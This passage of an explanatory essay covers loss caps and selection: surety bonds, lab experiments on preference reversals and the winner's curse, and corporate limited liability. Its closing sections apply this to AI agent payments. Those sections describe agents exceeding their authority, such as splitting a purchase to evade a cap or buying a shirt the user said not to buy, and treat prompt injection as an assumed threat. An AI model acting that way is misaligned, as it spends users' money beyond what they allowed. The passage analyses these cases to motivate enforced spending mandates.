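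According to Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2009), in *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement*, financially weak firms are at least as likely to win a contract as strong ones, however it is awarded, if the sponsor can't see the firms' finances and only the winner exchanges money with the sponsor. If a strong firm would accept a lower price for a better chance of winning, a weak firm would too, because it has more protection if costs turn out high. To reduce the risk of default, the sponsor can at most stop favoring weak firms, for instance by fixing a price and drawing the winner at random. Partly for this reason, Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025), in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, recommend adding some randomness to some public auctions, though the evidence from practice is still modest.

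### Surety bonds

A sponsor can avoid this result by bringing in someone who can see the firms' finances. With a surety bond, a specialized company (the surety) promises to help finish the job or pay the sponsor up to a fixed amount if the contractor fails. The contractor pays a fee for the bond. Before deciding whether to issue one and at what price, the surety examines the contractor's accounts, past jobs, staff and references. The United States introduced bonds for public construction in 1894, after officials found that most firms that went bankrupt during public projects had been close to bankruptcy before they won the work.

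In the example of the job that costs 80 or 120, suppose the sponsor requires a bond of 40. If we ignore what it costs the surety to set that money aside, competition between sureties leads to these fees:

| Contractor's own money | Fee for the bond | Surety's payment if the job costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 0 |

Each fee is half of the surety's possible payment, since the high cost occurs half the time. Once contractors have to cover these fees, all of them need a price of 100. The poor contractor loses its advantage because it now pays in advance for the losses it would have left to the sponsor. Small Texas oil producers faced a similar charge when they had to insure against damage they couldn't pay for.

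In the model, the bond removes weak firms' advantage and ensures that somebody finishes the work, but it doesn't exclude those firms. With a smaller bond of 20, firms with less than 10 would still bid too low. A bond larger than the model's would tie up money needlessly, and Calveras and colleagues argue that the usual American requirement, a bond equal to the full contract price, can be excessive.

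They also explain why a bank's letter of credit is a poor substitute. The bank asks the contractor to pledge its own assets, so the bank takes no risk and has no reason to investigate. The pledge also leaves the contractor with less cash to survive a bad surprise. Like the fund manager's deposit, a letter of credit ties up the agent's money without revealing anything about the agent to the principal.

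Surety bonds also seem to work in practice. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, studied American federal contracts from 2005 to 2015, using a change in the contract size above which construction projects required a bond. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. Sureties seem to have achieved this by both choosing and monitoring contractors, but the study doesn't establish how much each contributed. Bonds may also exclude some capable firms. Many people believe that the requirement keeps out businesses owned by women and minorities, but according to *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites*, neither side has offered much evidence.

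### Agents who aren't trying to deceive anyone

Oz and the poor contractor know what they are doing. Their preferences are coherent, and they respond sensibly to a cap on their losses. But other unskilled managers are sincere, like the fools Taleb and Sandis describe. Foster and Young note that investors suffer either way.

An incoherent agent can also pass for a skilled one. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences but otherwise invests well, earning an extra 5% a year. Each year it has a one in 21 chance of meeting a trader who can take everything it has through a series of swaps. Until that happens, its record is identical to a skilled manager's. Its chance of lasting ten years is 61%, the same as that of an imitator of the same returns.

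The results about deposits carry over less well, because they concern who will choose to take part, and penalties don't deter people who wrongly expect to avoid them. Even pooled deposits won't necessarily keep out a manager who wrongly believes that a 5% return is guaranteed. If each of the two managers thinks the other is the unskilled one, both will enter. The scheme can then take money from the mistaken manager only after a crash, by which time half of the investor's money has gone too.

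Auctions have a similar weakness. Calveras and colleagues mention that a firm may bid low because it has underestimated its costs, but they leave such mistakes aside because the firm will normally pay for them. A firm with almost no money cannot cover them, so the sponsor pays for honest mistakes as well as deliberate gambles. A surety that studies the job and the firm's past work might catch both.

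Inspecting an agent more closely may reveal one fault and miss another. A principal who read Oz's contracts would find him out immediately, but Oz would pass any test for cyclic preferences. The incoherent agent's investments might look sound, but a principal could discover its cyclic preferences within minutes by offering it a few swaps for small sums.

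## Laboratory evidence on whether losses correct or remove inconsistent choosers

Since the 1980s, experimenters have offered people swaps of this kind and profited from those whose preferences were inconsistent. Others have let people bid in auctions until they learned to bid less or went broke. Both kinds of experiment test the premise that losses correct bad policies or remove the people who hold them.

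### Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher

Several experiments have used the following pair of bets. The "P bet" wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The "$ bet" wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people say they would rather play the P bet, but name a higher price for the $ bet when they value each one separately. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

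In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found this pattern in three experiments. Some subjects named buying prices and others selling prices, and some played the bets for real while others earned an hourly wage. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, so the $16 prize influences the price more than it influences a straight choice between the bets.

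In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott ran experiments designed to discredit preference reversal, but people still reversed their preferences when real money was at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested their bets in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), and found reversals among casino gamblers as well as students.

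An experimenter can turn a reversal into a money pump. Suppose someone prefers the P bet to the $ bet, but values the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6, and will buy or sell at those prices. The experimenter sells them the $ bet for $6, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for $4. They now have no bet and are $2 poorer, and the experimenter can start again.

### How much people had to lose

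Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, used trades like these against their subjects. People's prices moved closer to their choices, so each reversal cost them less, but reversals remained common. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found that reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds of exploitation. If each round costs $2, as in the example, three rounds cost only $6.

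Losses can make a person much less profitable to exploit without making them fully coherent, so the two findings are closer than they may seem. If someone's prices differ by 20 cents instead of $2, a trader can still exploit them but needs ten times as many rounds to take the same amount.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found in *Rationality spillovers* that people also became more consistent in a setting where nobody disciplined them, even when the choices there were hypothetical or concerned environmental risks instead of money. They eliminated their reversals by lowering the prices they stated. In the example, someone who cuts their price for the $ bet from $6 to $3.50 can still prefer the P bet, and the money pump no longer works on them.

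This could mean that the losses corrected a pricing mistake without changing people's underlying preferences. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found fewer reversals when people revealed their values through choices instead of naming prices, which also suggests that pricing is part of the problem. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed earlier data and found that, with payments that reward honest answers, a model of stable preferences plus random error fits as well as any model could. If they are right, many of these subjects had coherent preferences but reported them badly.

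But pricing mistakes can't explain every cycle. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) still found systematic cycles in an experiment designed so that neither the pricing task nor the method of payment could produce them. It is less clear that a few small losses would correct these participants, because they have no mistaken price to lower.

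The experiments also make learning unusually easy, because one person offers all the trades within a few minutes and the loss is visible immediately. A later paper by the same researchers, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept in Repeated Markets* (2007), argues that this sort of targeted exploitation isn't a normal part of market experience. Someone who loses $2 to one trader in January and another $2 to a different trader in June may never connect the two losses.

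Ordinary trading may also teach consistency. In *The Market* (2004), List and Millimet report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. Experienced traders might have been more consistent to begin with, so in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (2005) they gave some of their subjects market experience. They studied more than 380 people aged 6 to 18 and tested whether each person's choices could all come from one consistent set of preferences. This evidence makes learning more plausible outside the money-pump laboratory, though children and teenagers may learn faster than established firms.

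Short experiments may also make people look less consistent than they are. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked people to consider the same bets played once, 10 times or 100 times. The usual preference reversals appeared for a single play and weakened for repeated play. An agent that makes thousands of similar decisions might therefore have fewer reversals to correct.

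### The winner's curse

Nobody in the preference-reversal experiments had to leave because of their losses. In auction experiments people do, so researchers can compare learning with removal.

Suppose six people bid for an item that is worth the same to all of them, but none of them knows its value. Each receives an estimate that may be up to $15 too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. The average estimate is right, but the highest of the six is too high by an average of

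(6 − 1)/(6 + 1) × $15 ≈ $10.71

The person with the highest estimate usually wins. If everyone bids their estimate, the winner overpays by $10.71 on average, an effect called the winner's curse. To break even, each person has to bid $10.71 below their estimate, and in the standard theory of such auctions they should bid about $15 below it.

Victims of the winner's curse forget that winning an auction suggests their estimate was too high. They needn't have cyclic preferences, but their mistake is unintentional and produces a fairly steady loss, so these auctions show how losses affect people who are sincerely wrong.

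### Did a cap cause the overbidding?

In 1986 John Kagel and Dan Levin reported that experienced laboratory bidders still suffered from the winner's curse. Their subjects received some money at the start and had to leave if they lost it all. Hansen and Lott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, argued that these bidders might have been calculating correctly. Someone with $2 left who overpays by $12 loses only $2, so a high bid offers a chance of profit at little risk. On this view, the bidders were shifting risk to the experimenters, who bore any loss beyond a bidder's remaining money.

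Kagel and Levin (1991) replied that nearly all their subjects had enough money to make overbidding a bad idea even with losses capped. Theory favors slightly higher bids once a balance falls low enough, but the disputed bids were often far too high for this to explain.

Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse*, tested the objection by making the cap on losses much less important. They ran auctions with groups of seven undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology. Buyers agreed to work off any losses at $10 an hour, and a second auction held at the same time gave them another source of income. Only one person had to work, for about an hour, to cover a loss of $8.

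The winner's curse still occurred. In the first ten auctions, each of the two groups of buyers lost money eight times, and their average profits were −$7.90 and −$8.31 per auction. In the remaining auctions, they lost money in 4 of 10 and 2 of 7, and made a profit on average. The buyers were improving, but they still earned much less than they could have in theory.

Lind and Plott also ran three series of auctions in which nobody could go bankrupt. Each person owned an item of uncertain value. Whoever asked the lowest price sold theirs, and the others received the item's value in cash. A seller who asked too little gave up some profit but never had to pay anything. Sellers still asked too little in 46 of 92 auctions.

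One group of sellers showed no improvement over 40 auctions, underpricing the item in 5 of the first 10 and 8 of the last 10. Mistakes cost this group only about 1.3 cents per auction on average, so its members had little reason to learn. The sellers' auctions are therefore good evidence that the curse doesn't depend on bankruptcy, but weaker evidence that it would persist if mistakes were expensive.

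A cap on losses can still make overbidding worse. *Common value auctions with default* reports an experiment that compared auctions where the winner could refuse to pay with auctions where the winner could not. People bid more aggressively when they could default, and the seller always did better by not allowing default. Hansen and Lott were right that limited liability encourages high bids, but it explains little of the overbidding in Lind and Plott's auctions.

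### Learning or leaving?

Experienced bidders usually do better than beginners, either because individuals have learned or because the worst bidders have left. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, tried to separate these explanations with 251 students at Ohio State University.

The students came for one session of 30 auctions and could return about a week later for another 36. Each auction had six active bidders, each with an estimate within $15 of the true value. Students started with $10 or $15, and anyone whose balance reached zero had to stop bidding. Some also had an even chance of winning 50 cents in a lottery after each auction.

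In the first week, 37.4% of the students went bankrupt and winners lost an average of $2.47 per auction. In the second week, winners made an average profit of $0.75. From these averages alone, one might conclude that losses had taught the students to bid sensibly.

But only about 61% of the bankrupt students came back for the second session, compared with 75% of all students. To measure the effect, Casari and colleagues held back one group's show-up fee and half its first-week earnings until the second session, and 96% returned. This group improved much less between the two weeks than groups with ordinary incentives appeared to. Casari and colleagues estimate that the departure of weaker bidders accounted for a little over 60% of the apparent learning between sessions among women, and 75% or more among men.

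These percentages are rough because the underlying bid estimates have margins of error of a dollar or more, and some of the changes are no larger than that. Students also left voluntarily between weeks. One who had done badly might have stayed away out of discouragement or because the session had paid too little, much as a founder might give up before running out of money. Still, the experiment gives clear evidence of selection, which an observer could easily mistake for learning.

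### Ruin before the lesson

Within the first session, selection had almost the opposite effect. Among students with fairly typical test scores who were not studying business, economics, science or engineering, about 46% of those who started with $10 and no lottery went bankrupt, compared with 42% of those with $10 and a lottery and 20% of those with $15 and a lottery. Casari and colleagues compared how far below their estimates people in these groups bid.

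| Students | Estimated discount in auction 1 | Estimated discount in auction 30 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with $15 | $3.92 | $10.42 | $6.50 |
| Women with $10 | $6.37 | $8.44 | $2.08 |
| Men with $15 | $11.20 | $12.76 | $1.57 |
| Men with $10 | $9.82 | $10.02 | $0.20 |

A discount of $10.71 was enough to break even. Women with the larger balance overbid badly at first but had nearly reached this discount by the end of the session. With the smaller balance, many of the people who had the most to learn went bankrupt before they could learn to discount enough.

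The extra money seems to have helped mainly by keeping people in the auction. Casari and colleagues estimate that starting with $15 instead of $10 lowered a student's first bid by only 53 cents. We would expect a drop if people take less risk when they have more to lose, but this one is far too small to explain overbidding of several dollars. People with more cash also bid less in auctions where everyone knows exactly what the item is worth to them, so even the 53 cents may have little to do with limited liability.

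Not everyone learned to stop overbidding. Students with test scores below the national median and students in business and economics still overbid on average in the second week, even in the group where nearly everyone returned. A filter might be useful for people like these, but in the first week it couldn't separate them from people who only needed more practice.

A filter can also fail because of who chooses to enter. Casari and Cason (2016), in *Common Value Auctions with Voluntary and Qualified Entry*, had people bid in tasks with low, medium and high stakes, and compared three ways of deciding who entered each task. Overbidding and bankruptcy were more common when people chose for themselves than when the experimenters assigned them at random. Admitting only those with the best earnings so far reduced overbidding only slightly, so a short record of good results was a weak guide to skill,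 as it is for fund managers.

### Balances that refill

Even if an extra $5 helps people learn, an unlimited supply of money may not help them more. According to Casari and colleagues, one version of the experiment in *Endogenous Entry and Exit in Common Value Auctions* (Cox, Dinkin and Swarthout, 2001) gave people enough money to survive any single auction and restored their balance after each one. To limit the expense, the experimenters paid people for only 3 of the 30 auctions, picked at random at the end. The winner's curse was significantly worse than in otherwise identical auctions that paid people each time.

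This is the closest the auction experiments come to testing a refill, but it does not isolate the refill's effect. People knew that their balance would return to its starting level and that any particular loss would probably never count. Casari and colleagues suspect that possible losses attract less attention than immediate ones. If so, the delay in payment may have done as much harm as the refill.

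The contrast with the students who started with $15 still suggests that refilling people's balances gives them time to learn but removes one of their reasons to do so. The students' larger balance also gave them time, but each loss remained visible and brought them closer to leaving.

### When other people bear the loss

The main problem in the auctions was error. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, instead studied deliberate carelessness among 112 students in Magdeburg, Germany. In each round, a student had €1.50 and faced a possible loss of €1. The student could spend up to 50 cents on prevention. Each cent reduced the chance of the loss by two percentage points, and spending all 50 removed the risk.

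A student who bore the whole loss saved 2 cents on average for each cent they spent, so the theory predicts they would spend all 50 cents. In another version, groups of four shared all their losses equally, so each cent a student spent saved the group 2 cents but that student only half a cent. A purely selfish student would therefore spend nothing.

Students who bore their own losses spent an average of 88% of the maximum on precautions, and those who shared their losses spent 57%. Sharing losses therefore made students less careful, as the theory of moral hazard predicts, but spending fell by 31 percentage points rather than the predicted 100. Students who had just caused a loss tended to spend more in the next round, even though other people had borne three-quarters of it.

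This restraint weakened over time. Average spending in the groups that shared losses fell by about 1.3 cents per round, and the share of students who spent nothing rose from about 10% in the first round to more than a quarter in the last. Students tended to spend less after others in their group had caused losses. The experiment lasted only ten rounds, played within an hour, so it can't show where this decline would end. The students also knew that the people bearing their losses were in the same session, whereas a company's creditors or a polluted town may be far away.

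Limited liability may also affect what people believe. In *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, people invested more in the same opportunity, and were more optimistic about it, when its failure could harm someone else. They seem to have justified the investment by persuading themselves that it was safer than it was. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019), by contrast, found that limited liability increased willingness to take risks but left beliefs unchanged. The difference matters because people who have talked themselves into optimism, like the fools Taleb and Sandis describe, may not stop until they have lost money.

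### The missing experiment

None of these experiments both varied a loss cap and directly measured how much a trader could extract from people's inconsistent preferences. The experiment on default varied a cap but measured overbidding, while the preference-reversal experiments measured exploitability without comparing caps.

Nearly all of these experiments also capped subjects' losses. Experimenters usually can't collect more from subjects than they gave them, as Lind and Plott point out, so subjects risk only the money they were given. Lind and Plott's buyers and the gamblers in Las Vegas are partial exceptions. People may learn less from losing $10 of an experimenter's money than from losing a month's wages, but someone who has staked their savings may be ruined before they learn anything.

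A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could find people who reverse their preferences and give each person $10, $100, or $10 that refills whenever it runs low. They could then offer everyone the same losing trades and count how many rounds each person accepts. Someone with $10 could afford only three rounds of the bets in the earlier example, because they would then have $4 left and the $ bet costs $6. If that person stopped trading, the experimenters couldn't tell whether they had learned or run out of money. They would need to invite the person back a week later, provide another $10 and see whether the person accepted the same trades.

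## Caps set by principals compared with legal limits on liability

An experimenter who gives someone $10 to trade with also pays for the losses and decides whether to hand over another $10. For the owners of a limited company, the law sets the limit, other people pay for any losses beyond it, and the owners can decide whether to start again. A legal limit and a principal's cap of the same size can therefore affect selection differently.

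| | Legal limit on liability | Cap set by a principal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss beyond the cap | Falls on lenders or victims | Doesn't happen, if the cap works |
| Loss below the cap | Falls on the owners | Falls on the principal |
| Who decides whether the agent continues | The owners, while they have money or can raise it | The principal |
| What splitting can do | Let the owners lower their cap | Let the agent exceed its cap |

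### The same tail loss under each cap

The reckless policy from the earlier example earns an extra 3 per round but has a 1% chance of losing 1,000. A principal might cap every loss at 100 without affecting gains. For example, a bank's system might close a trading program's position as soon as it is down 100. The expected loss would then be 1 per round, making the reckless policy better than the prudent one by 2. The cap prevents the other 900 from being lost, so nobody has to pay it.

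| Cap | Holder's result, either kind of cap | Everyone's result, liability cap | Everyone's result, preventive cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2 | −7 | +2 |
| 300 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 600 | −3 | −7 | −3 |
| None | −7 | −7 | −7 |

Investors who look only at the holder's results will favor the reckless policy below 300 under either kind of cap. This is a failure of selection only under a liability cap, where the policy leaves people worse off by 7 per round overall, because under a preventive cap the reckless policy is the better one.

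This depends on the cap working as intended. The prudent policy would be better if the cap also blocked so many good trades that the extra earnings fell from 3 to less than 1. It would also be better if the cap failed to prevent the full loss of 1,000 in more than about 22% of cases, for instance because a price fell too fast for the system to sell.

The greater danger is that someone later trusts the reckless policy without the cap. After 1,000 rounds the policy would be about 2,000 ahead, and the principal might therefore raise its limit or copy it into a program without one. Without a cap, the lead would shrink by an average of 7 per round and be gone after about 286 rounds.

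The record doesn't show this, because every large loss is entered as 100. Without the cap, the policy would still be slightly better than the prudent one, by 0.5 per round, if those losses were 250, but much worse if they were 1,000. To tell these cases apart, the principal could estimate how large each loss would have been had it not intervened, or raise the cap slowly and see whether the losses grow with it.

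An agent that chose the reckless policy because of the cap would drop it when the cap was lifted, as the indebted owner would under unlimited liability. The problem is therefore mainly with agents that don't adjust, including programs that someone has copied without knowing why they did well.

### Lenders can charge for risk, but accident victims can't

Limited liability would be hard to defend if it only moved losses from owners to other people. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in an influential 1985 defense that it lets people invest without having to supervise a company or one another. Carney (1998) surveys this and other arguments for it in *Limited Liability*.

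Under the usual rule for partnerships, creditors can collect all of a firm's debts from any one partner. A rich investor would then need to watch the managers closely and check whether the other investors could pay their share. Investing in many companies would make a claim more likely. If each company independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, someone with shares in 20 companies has about an 18% chance of facing a claim that year. Easterbrook and Fischel also expected that unlimited liability would make managers reject some worthwhile projects as too risky.

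Limited liability may help to remove bad managers. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so a share is worth about as much to a rich buyer as to a poor one, and a wealthy investor can buy a large stake in a badly run company without risking their other assets. An investor with a large stake has good reason to replace poor managers and often has the votes to do it.

Lenders bear part of the loss beyond the cap, but they can charge for it in advance. If a company has a 5% chance of failing and repaying nothing, a lender needs about 5.3% interest to break even. If the chance is 10%, the lender needs about 11.1%. A company that lenders believe to be reckless therefore pays more every year, even when nothing goes wrong. In effect, the interest turns a tail loss into a steady one, which removes bad policies much sooner. (It works less well if the company switches to a riskier project after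 borrowing.)

A family whose well a company poisons had no chance to charge the company interest for that risk, as a lender could. Lenders may protect such people indirectly by requiring safety measures or insurance, so that paying damages doesn't leave the company unable to repay its loans. But this gives lenders no reason to care about harm beyond what the company could pay. In the United States, lenders with a claim on particular assets also get paid from those assets before accident victims do.

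For this reason, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay for such harm in proportion to their holdings. If a company left $50 million of damages unpaid, someone with 0.01% of the shares would owe $5,000. Investors wouldn't need to check each other's wealth, because nobody would have to pay another shareholder's part.

Critics doubted that courts could collect the money from thousands of people. They also expected shares in dangerous companies to end up with investors whom courts couldn't easily reach. When American bank shareholders had double liability, the authorities collected only about 51% of what they demanded, although many shareholders were probably insolvent.

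Carney describes how American Express operated without limited liability until 1965. It had as many as 25,000 shareholders, who were liable in proportion to their holdings, and its shares traded normally. This shows that a stock market can work under proportional liability. But American Express seemed unlikely to injure large numbers of people, so its history doesn't show that investors would accept the same liability in a chemical company.

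### Companies that can't pay for the harm they do

Even if shareholders were liable, a small company and its owner might together have too little to pay for a serious accident. The economist Steven Shavell concluded in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause will tend to take too little care, engage in too much risky activity and buy too little insurance.

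Suppose an accident would do 1,000 of harm, and a precaution costing 5 a year would cut the annual chance of one from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents 10 of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But a company with assets of 100 can't pay more than 100, so the precaution saves it only 1 a year. If the company is liable for every accident, it needs assets of more than 500 before the precaution saves it more than it costs.

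Under a rule that makes the company liable only if it failed to take the precaution, taking it removes the liability completely. The precaution then saves the company 2% of its assets rather than 1%, so it is worth taking if the company has assets of more than 250. But this rule requires a court to know which precautions were reasonable and whether the company took them.

Courts can also make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Carney reports that courts do this mostly when a company has few owners, as subsidiaries do, and almost never with large public companies. They usually want evidence that the owners mixed the company's money with their own, moved its assets out of reach or misled creditors, though in some places too little capital is enough. When this succeeds, it can help selection as well as deterrence, because the person who ran the company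 badly has less money left to start another. But an owner who keeps proper accounts may avoid veil piercing.

Minimum capital rules raise the cap for every company. In the tail-loss example, a minimum of 300 would be just enough to remove the reckless policy's advantage. But for a policy with the same extra earnings and a 0.1% chance of disaster, the minimum would have to be 3,000, so no single figure suits every business. Carney describes such rules as common in Europe but crude, because they don't depend on how risky a company's business is. American states had abandoned them by the 1990s.

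Compulsory insurance can be more precise, as in the Texas oil industry. If a company with a cap of 100 follows the reckless policy, other people bear an average loss of 9 per round. An insurer that recognized the policy would charge at least 9, leaving the company at least 7 worse off than a prudent one. But an insurer that couldn't tell the two companies apart would have to charge both the same premium, and the reckless one would still be ahead by 2.

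Insurance is sometimes unavailable or too expensive. Carney cites estimates that administrative and other costs can add as much as 25% to premiums. Insurers may refuse to cover disasters whose likelihood and size they can't estimate, and mandatory insurance may keep small companies out of the market. For some activities, regulators may have to require particular precautions directly, although their own incentives to balance costs against benefits are weak.

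### Ten companies instead of one

Owners can weaken most of these remedies by dividing a business. Suppose a company with assets of 1,000 runs ten trucks, and each driver can follow either the prudent or the reckless policy. An accident costing 1,000 could take everything the company has, so the owner bears the full loss and does better with the prudent policy.

If the owner instead gives each truck its own company with assets of 100, a single accident can cost the owner at most 100. The reckless policy is then better for the owner by 2 per truck per round. Reorganizing the business has reversed the choice without making the owner poorer or the trucks safer. It has also weakened the filter, because nine companies survive an accident that would have ruined the single company.

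Carney reports that large corporations have increasingly put dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries as the damages they might owe have grown. A company can also keep its valuable equipment in a separate firm and rent it back, which leaves an accident victim little to claim. Hansmann and Kraakman recognized that their proposal might similarly encourage corporations to hand risky subsidiaries to individual shareholders. But the parts of a divided company may work together less efficiently.

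### Mandates that an agent can't overrule

A principal's cap works only if someone other than the agent enforces it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents, does this through spending mandates, recorded authorizations that specify what an agent may buy and for how much. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads) can't be prevented, and therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker.

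Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The user approves these conditions on a screen that the agent's language model doesn't control, which produces a signed "open" mandate. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. The merchant's software checks the items, and the company that holds the user's payment details checks the amount and the recipient. These checks follow fixed rules and don't rely on a language model's judgment. If a condition fails or the software doesn't recognize it, the payment goes through only if the user approves it.

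The limit is a preventive cap on spending. According to the AP2 documentation, an agent may still choose badly, but the worst-case effects are "strictly bounded."

Mandates can also contain refills. A mandate for up to 12 monthly payments of at most 20 each allows the agent to spend 240 in a year. If the user adds a total budget of 100, the payments stop after five full ones. The documentation recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, so an agent with a single task loses its authority unless the user renews it. A monthly mandate continues until the user stops it.

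A company's owner can split a business to lose less, whereas an agent that splits a purchase to evade a cap can make its principal lose more. For example, an agent with a limit of 100 per payment might buy something costing 300 in three parts. A total budget prevents this because the companies checking the payments keep a running total. AP2 also requires a part of the agent's software outside the language model to prevent overlapping purchases, so that the agent can't use one authorization several times before anyone records the first purchase. The companies checking the payments may reject overlapping purchases too, but they don't have to. A user who gives five agents separate budgets of 100 must still remember that the total is 500.

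A limit on payments also leaves other kinds of harm uncapped. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that when agents operate inside people's online accounts, some of the risks fall on the platform or other users. An agent with a budget of 20 could still expose private data worth far more. The budget would be a preventive cap on its owner's spending but wouldn't protect anyone else.

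Under ancient Roman law, Carney writes, the head of a household had to pay a son's or slave's debts only up to the amount of money he had entrusted to them. The entrusted sum capped his liability, and any further loss fell on the people who had dealt with the son or slave. Some people have proposed giving an AI agent a company of its own, which could have a similar effect.

### Approval of every purchase

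OpenAI began with a stricter arrangement. ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) states that every purchase requires a security check. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, and each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

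This gives the principal a chance to notice a bad agent before paying for its mistakes. Someone who rejects five of its proposed purchases in a week will probably stop using it, even if it has never lost them any money. A spending limit doesn't give the principal that chance while the agent stays below it.

But the approval screen shows only the agent's choice, without the alternatives. A user can refuse a $900 sofa they dislike but may not know that another shop sells the same sofa for $700. People who approve dozens of small purchases may also stop reading them carefully. The approval step is also likely to be temporary. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to their agents completely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods.

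Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes this change, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. As an example of what could go wrong, she describes a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorized the spending, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

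The budget capped the family's loss at $5,000, but it did nothing to make the agent choose well. If the trip is worth only $3,000 to them, they have lost $2,000 even though the agent stayed within its budget. They will at least notice that the flights are on the wrong weekend and may never use the agent again. But they could keep using an agent for years if it booked pleasant holidays and paid 5% too much for each.

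Wagman suggests adding the user's priorities to a mandate, along with rules such as asking before buying anything nonrefundable. Payment software can enforce that rule if the merchant marks which fares are refundable. The software would have more trouble enforcing a preference for a hotel close enough to the beach to be worth the price, because that requires the judgment the user wanted the agent to exercise.

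### When someone else refunds the mistake

So far, the principal has paid for every loss below the cap, but with payment cards, the law and the card networks protect cardholders from some losses. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a planned system that combines the two kinds of cap. Users would set spending limits and approval rules for their agents, and Visa would handle fraud, refunds and chargebacks (payments taken back from a merchant after a dispute).

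American law has long limited what cardholders owe for unauthorized payments. For credit cards, the limit is $50. For debit cards, it is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and up to $500 after that. A customer who does not report unauthorized payments on a bank statement within 60 days may have to bear all those made after that period. These rules cap the cardholder's liability, but someone else still bears the rest of the loss.

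However, the limits apply only to unauthorized payments, which probably excludes most of an authorized agent's mistakes. A credit card payment is unauthorized only if the person making it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. In Martin v. American Express (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but nobody enforced that cap. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court decided that the legal limit of $50 didn't apply.

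The debit card rules are more explicit. A customer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, unless the customer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, so it is unclear how they apply to software, particularly software that never sees the card number.

The holiday is the easier case, because the agent had authority to spend and stayed within its budget. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a harder one. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop receives what looks like a valid order from the user's account. A court might focus on the user's instruction or on the access the user gave the agent.

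Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, whereas the federal debit rules don't cover this. The right to dispute wouldn't help the family with the bad holiday, because the merchants delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that existing dispute procedures may help in some cases but don't clearly establish who should pay for an agent's poor judgment. Signed mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2's designers list accountability among the questions that current payment systems can't resolve.

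If lawmakers or card companies extended protection to agents' mistakes, users would have less reason to replace a poor agent. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost its user 20 a month, and finding a better agent takes time worth 60. Replacing the agent saves 240 over a year, so it is worth the time. If the card company refunds 80% of the losses, the user loses only 48 a year and keeps the agent, and other people pay the remaining 192. In this example, the user would keep the agent at any refund rate above 75%.

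The user would also have less reason to write careful instructions. Refunds that users must claim one by one would have a weaker effect than automatic ones, because claiming takes time and, like approving a refill, draws attention to the loss. A fixed charge for each claim would also preserve some of the user's incentive, but it would discourage users from reporting small losses.

However, refunds needn't protect bad agents if the party paying for them can improve or withdraw the agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to pay when their software exceeds its instructions. A provider that paid for the same small fault in thousands of accounts would have good reason to find it, even though no single user would.

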